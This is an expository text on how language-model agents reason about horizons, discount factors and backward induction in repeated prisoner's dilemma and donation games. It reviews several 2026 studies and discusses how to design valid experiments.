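Suppose Ann thinks Ben will make the same move as her with probability q, whichever move she chooses. In a single round of the standard game, she then expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good if q is at least 5/7, or about 71 per cent. This calculation doesn't involve the future, so it applies in the last round as well as the first, and backward induction has no last-round defection to start from.

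Cooperation based on such reasoning is sometimes called superrationality. It conflicts with the definition of Nash equilibrium, which holds Ben's strategy fixed while Ann considers changing hers. If Ben's move doesn't depend on Ann's, she gains by defecting whatever he does, even if their programs are similar. Defenders of superrationality reply that Ann can't hold Ben's move fixed if the same reasoning produces both moves. The strongest results so far concern agents designed for particular games, rather than general learners that arrive at such cooperation by themselves.

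## Language-model agents in games with stated and unstated endings

A designer who trains a Q-learner chooses its discount factor and the length of its episodes, but an experimenter who asks a language model to play a repeated game chooses neither, because the model's training is over before the game begins. A language model is a program that continues text, so before each move the experimenter sends it a prompt with the rules, the history so far and a request for a move. Its horizon therefore depends on how it responds to what the prompt says about later rounds.

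The prompt can name the last round, give the probability of another round, or state how much to discount later payoffs. If it does none of these, the model has only the habits it learned from text about how people behave, textbook accounts of the prisoner's dilemma, and further training to be helpful.

Small differences in wording can change the kind of horizon. "The game ends after round 10" sets a fixed deadline, provided the model can tell which round it is in. "Ten rounds remain", repeated unchanged in every prompt, would describe a horizon that is always ten rounds away.

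### A donation game with three discount factors and a known end

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied both the stated ending and the stated discount factor. Nine agents running on the same model play a donation game. In each round, a donor meets a recipient and can give up 1 point so that the recipient gets 5. Each player alternates between the two roles, and no pair meets twice. Nine players can form 36 pairs, so a game of 36 rounds gives each player eight encounters, four as donor and four as recipient.

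Players can't reward or punish a partner they will never meet again. In the main version, the recipient therefore publishes a message about the donor that everyone can read, which Zhu and colleagues call gossip. Suppose that players donate only to those with a clean record. A donor then pays 1 now, receives 5 in the next encounter, pays 1 in the one after that, and so on. With discount factor δ, this is worth

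(5δ − 1)/(1 − δ²)

while refusing to donate is worth 0. Donating therefore pays if δ is at least 1/5. It is worth about −0.5 points at δ = 0.1, 2 points at δ = 0.5 and 198 points at δ = 0.99.

The prompt described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and stated the discount factor. It also said either that rounds continue indefinitely or that the game lasts exactly 36 rounds. Play stopped after 36 rounds in both cases, so the difference lay in what the models read. With five runs per setting, the models donated at these rates when gossip was possible:

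| Model | Endless, δ = 0.1 | Endless, δ = 0.5 | Endless, δ = 0.99 | Known end, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% | 54% |
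| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |

Standard errors reach 25 percentage points, so some of these figures are rough. The top two models follow the theory closely. They hardly ever donate at δ = 0.1, where donating can't be worthwhile, and usually do at δ = 0.5. GPT-4o mini donates almost regardless of the horizon, and LLaMA 4 Maverick doesn't respond consistently to the discount factor.

The most informative comparison is between the endless game with δ = 0.5 and the game with a known end. A player's eight encounters in the known-end game have nearly equal weights, which add up to about 7.7, while the weights in the endless game add up to only 2. A first-round donor could gain about 15 points from lasting cooperation in the known-end game, but only 2 in the endless game. Yet six of the eight models donated between 36 and 97 per cent of the time in the endless game and at most 2 per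 cent of the time in the known-end game, so a known end affected their donations more than the total weight of the future did.

The models also wrote short justifications for their moves. In one, at δ = 0.5, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 put the value of cooperating at about 2 and that of defecting at about −0.333. The first figure is correct, and the second fits a player who refuses to donate once, then keeps donating but receives nothing. A player who also stopped donating would get 0, which is still less than 2. A written justification may not reflect what produced the move, but this one shows that the model could use the discount factor in a calculation.

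Earlier work on public-goods games suggested that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these models respond more strongly to incentives, so they cooperate less in some games and more in others.

### Defection from the start

When the end of the game was known, six of the eight models refused to donate in nearly every round. They defected from the beginning, whereas among people who use threshold strategies, defection appears at the end and spreads to earlier rounds.

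GPT-4o mini, by contrast, usually donated even at its last opportunity. That opportunity is a quarter of each player's total, so a model that refused only then would donate 75 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini donated 96 per cent of the time, so even if every refusal came at a player's last opportunity, players donated on at least 84 per cent of those occasions.

LLaMA's 54 per cent is harder to interpret. Its players may have donated at first and stopped halfway through, or some runs may have been much more cooperative than others. Zhu and colleagues report averages over whole games, so readers can't tell these possibilities apart.

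The prompts may have favoured all-or-nothing behaviour. The template states the length of the game but has no field for the current round, so an agent has to work that out from its records. It needs to know the round to cooperate until just before the end, but not to defect throughout.

The prompt can also include a section on equilibrium reasoning, which recommends backward induction for games of fixed length. Zhu and colleagues report results without this section only for endless games. In those games, removing it made little difference to o4-mini or the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1, but donations fell from 73 to 46 per cent with Kimi K2 and rose from 60 to 91 per cent with Gemini. It remains unknown whether the models would defect from the start of a finite game if the prompt did not remind them of backward induction.

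Zhu and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma in which five players each met the other four once. The payoffs were 4 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating against a defector. When players could gossip and knew when the game would end, seven models cooperated at most 5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o mini cooperated 84 per cent of the time. In the endless version, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 cooperated every time and o4-mini did so 95 per cent of the time.

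In the same game without gossip, no later partner could learn what a player had done, so cooperating could not benefit the player whether or not the game had a known end. GPT-4o mini cooperated 23 per cent of the time when the prompt stated the number of rounds and 91 per cent when it described the game as endless. Describing the game as endless changed the model's behaviour without changing its incentives. An experimenter who saw only the difference in cooperation could easily mistake it for strategic reasoning about the future.

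(The published results for the donation game with a known end and no gossip are identical to those for this prisoner's dilemma. The average reward fits only the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so the donation-game figures are probably a copying error.)

### A deadline that nobody announced

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) correct the first version of their study. Seven models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, exchanging messages before each move. The data include 400 of these games, each lasting 15 rounds.

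The paper's first version described games of random length with a maximum that the players knew. If the players had known a maximum, backward induction would have predicted defection in every round, and the paper compared the models' cooperation with this prediction. But the prompt gave only the current round number and did not mention a maximum or the chance of continuing.

The corrected version withdraws the comparison. Conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium when players don't know when a game will end but think it likely enough to continue. The models' cooperation, which had seemed to contradict game theory, was therefore compatible with it. But it didn't prove that the models were using equilibrium reasoning, because nobody knew what they believed about the length of the game.

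A second error produced false defections. The experiment limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). Some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves, or 78 per cent. The first version had credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing", but Pechon-Elkins and Chun now retract that claim.

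Among valid replies, the models cooperated 94.5 per cent of the time in rounds 1 and 2, 89.4 per cent in rounds 9 and 10, and 89.5 per cent in rounds 11 to 15. In the uncorrected records, cooperation declined to 76 per cent, mainly because of Kimi K2's empty answers. This software artefact could have been mistaken for an end-game effect.

Players who don't know that round 15 is the last have no reason to treat it differently from round 14, so the steady cooperation up to round 15 doesn't show that models ignore deadlines.

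The corrected analysis still uses the unannounced deadline in one place. To estimate how sharply choices respond to payoffs, Pechon-Elkins and Chun use a formula that gives the future less weight once fewer than ten rounds remain. The models couldn't know how many rounds remained, so this part of the formula relies on information that only the experimenter had. Pechon-Elkins and Chun treat the resulting estimates as summaries of the data, not as measures of rationality.

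### What a valid test must tell the model

A prompt that tests backward induction must state which round is last, which round is being played, and that the other player has the same information, since cooperation can survive when the deadline isn't common knowledge. It must also state how each round affects the model's score and that nothing after the last round does. Otherwise, the model could reasonably cooperate to protect its reputation in later games.

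For a random ending, the prompt should give the chance of continuing and specify that it is the same after every round. Calling a game "infinite" is less precise, and other rules may contradict it. In the donation game, for example, the prompt describes play as continuing indefinitely, but nine players who never meet the same partner twice must stop after 36 rounds. The models couldn't easily infer this limit because the rules they were given don't state the number of players. A model that did infer it could start using backward induction, which the game was meant to rule out.

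To isolate the effect of the weights' shape, an experiment should also keep their total the same. As in Dal Bó's experiments with people, the model could play games with the same expected length, for example one of exactly ten rounds and one with a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round.

Before each move, the experimenter can ask the model to estimate how many rounds remain. The answer shows whether the model interpreted the prompt correctly, but the question may itself lead the model to reason about the ending, so some runs should omit it. The analysis should count empty replies as missing and report cooperation separately for each round.

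Experiments also need to describe the deadline in several ways, because a single description can't establish how a model responds to deadlines in general. In another game from the audit, where players could make false claims about a hidden number, GPT-4o mini bluffed in 8 per cent of the relevant cases under the original wording, which used the word "bluff", and in 65 to 67 per cent under two plainer descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59 per cent of the time under all three. Each figure comes from ten games of a model playing itself.

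### A theory of agents that predict and respond

Experiments cover particular models and prompts, while Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks which general abilities would lead language-model agents to an equilibrium without special training. The theory covers infinitely repeated games in which every player sees all the moves. Each player has a discount factor below 1, which the others don't need to know.

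Kang calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it updates its beliefs about the other players by Bayes' rule and learns to respond nearly optimally to those beliefs. Specifically, for any chosen tolerance, its strategy must eventually come within that tolerance of a best reply and stay there. This second condition applies only to histories that occur, so the agent doesn't have to learn what would have happened after moves that nobody made.

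Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so Kang doesn't assume that they always find the best reply. Instead, an agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent at random, according to its current beliefs, and plays a best reply to that hypothesis. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from this shortcut is at most

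1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 0.9 probability that Ben plays grim trigger and a 0.1 probability that he always defects. Her loss is at most 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, or 0.9 points per round in the standard game, whose payoffs run from 0 to 5. Once she is 99 per cent certain of his strategy, the limit falls to about 0.02, or 0.1 points per round. Any remaining doubt causes no loss if the strategies she is unsure between call for the same reply.

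Kang's main theorem is that if agents eventually predict play accurately and respond almost optimally to their predictions, then with probability 1 their play comes as close as desired to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. Their predictions become accurate if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Kang excludes a class of games, including rock-paper-scissors, in which play may not settle near any equilibrium, but the prisoner's dilemma isn't in that class.

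Kang argues that players can learn to predict opponents who are themselves learning, because a strategy specifies what to do after every possible history. An opponent's way of learning is part of that strategy, so the opponent's moves may change while the rule that produces them stays the same.

The grain-of-truth condition is much harder to meet for agents that draw hypotheses at random. Kang assumes that Ann has a finite list of strategies that includes Ben's true one, and that she eventually identifies it or one that calls for the same replies. But Ben's true strategy is his whole procedure of drawing hypotheses and replying to them, which may not be on Ann's list. The result for this procedure also assumes that the agent carries out its chosen plan, whereas an agent that draws a new hypothesis before every move might combine parts of different plans.

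The approximation can hide short-term temptations, as in other ε-equilibria. With δ = 0.99, a single gain of 2 points in the standard game is worth only 0.004 on Kang's normalised scale. Kang's measure of how closely play matches an equilibrium also gives little weight to distant rounds. Two patterns of play that agree for ten rounds and then differ completely are at most about 0.001 apart.

The theorem doesn't predict that agents will cooperate, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. It gives no limit on how long convergence takes, so a game of 15 or 36 rounds could end before the agents converge. It also doesn't cover games with a known last round.

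Kang also considers agents that predict only the next move and choose the best immediate reply. Under similar conditions, they end up in an equilibrium of the stage game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Such agents can fail to cooperate even when their forecasts are perfect, because they don't account for how their current move affects later ones. Similar convergence results hold for agents that have to learn their own payoffs from noisy private observations.

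To test these predictions, Kang had the model Qwen 3.5-27B play against itself in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about marketing promotions. The model chose its moves in three ways: by replying as it ordinarily would, by following a prompt to predict the next move and respond, and by using the procedure of drawing a hypothesis and planning a reply. Kang reports that the results fit the theory. Predicting one move ahead is often enough to reach a stage-game equilibrium, but only the planning procedure sustains equilibria that depend on future payoffs.

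In the planning version, the model picks its opponent's strategy from a fixed list. The procedure then simulates several possible replies and selects the one with the highest value. The result therefore applies to the model combined with this planning procedure. It doesn't show that a model with an ordinary prompt would plan this way, or that the model has a stable discount factor of its own.

### Why a model might cooperate near a known end

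If a model knows which round is last and still cooperates, there are at least four possible explanations, and each suggests a different test:

| Explanation | A test that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model reasons strategically but misreads the horizon | Cooperation near the end disappears once the model correctly states how many rounds remain |
| The model tolerates small losses | Cooperation in the last round falls when only that round's gain from defecting rises |
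| The model imitates people | Cooperation is high early on and collapses shortly before the end, as in human experiments |
| Training has made the model helpful | Cooperation continues in a single anonymous round, where it can bring no reward |

Misreading the horizon can't fully explain GPT-4o mini's behaviour. In the endless donation game, it donated every time at a discount factor of δ = 0.1, which is too low for donating to benefit it even if the game never ended. The model would also have to ignore or misinterpret δ.

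At δ = 0.1 in that game, donating lowers a player's payoff by about half a point if the others reward donors. Among the strongest reasoners, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 never donated, and o4-mini almost never did. If they expected such rewards, they weren't willing to give up even half a point.

Changing the length of the game would show whether a more cooperative model tolerates a loss in its average payoff or in its total payoff. In a longer game, the model should cooperate more often in the last round if its tolerance applies to the average, but not if it applies to the total.

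The idea that models imitate people doesn't fit most of the results from games with a known end. In the easy eight-round game of Embrey and colleagues, experienced players usually cooperated at first and defected by the end. In the donation game, six models hardly cooperated at all, and GPT-4o mini cooperated almost to the end. But the people played each match with a single partner, whereas the agents kept meeting strangers, so a fair comparison would need both to play the same game. Models may also imitate textbooks rather than players, and textbooks teach that rational players defect throughout a finite game.

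Helpfulness alone doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's behaviour either. In the endless donation game with δ = 0.99, it donated 99 per cent of the time with gossip and 36 per cent without it. A desire to help the recipient would give no reason to donate less when nobody else could find out.

Training a model to be helpful could even cause it to defect, because the prompt told the agents to maximise only their own payoff and a model that follows instructions will try to do so. Its refusal to donate would then show that it can carry out a selfish role, but would not establish that it is selfish without that instruction. An experimenter could test this by repeating the game with a neutral instruction, or with one to maximise the joint payoff.

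A game against a programmed opponent would distinguish several of the explanations. Suppose the model plays ten rounds of the standard game against grim trigger and knows the opponent's rule, as the people did in the experiments of Duffy and colleagues. The best reply is to defect only in the tenth round. A model may cooperate in all ten rounds if it misreads the horizon, accepts a loss of 2 points or tends to help the other player. If it accepts only small losses, raising the gain from defecting in the last round would make it defect there. A model that has merely learned that rational players defect in finite games would defect from the start.
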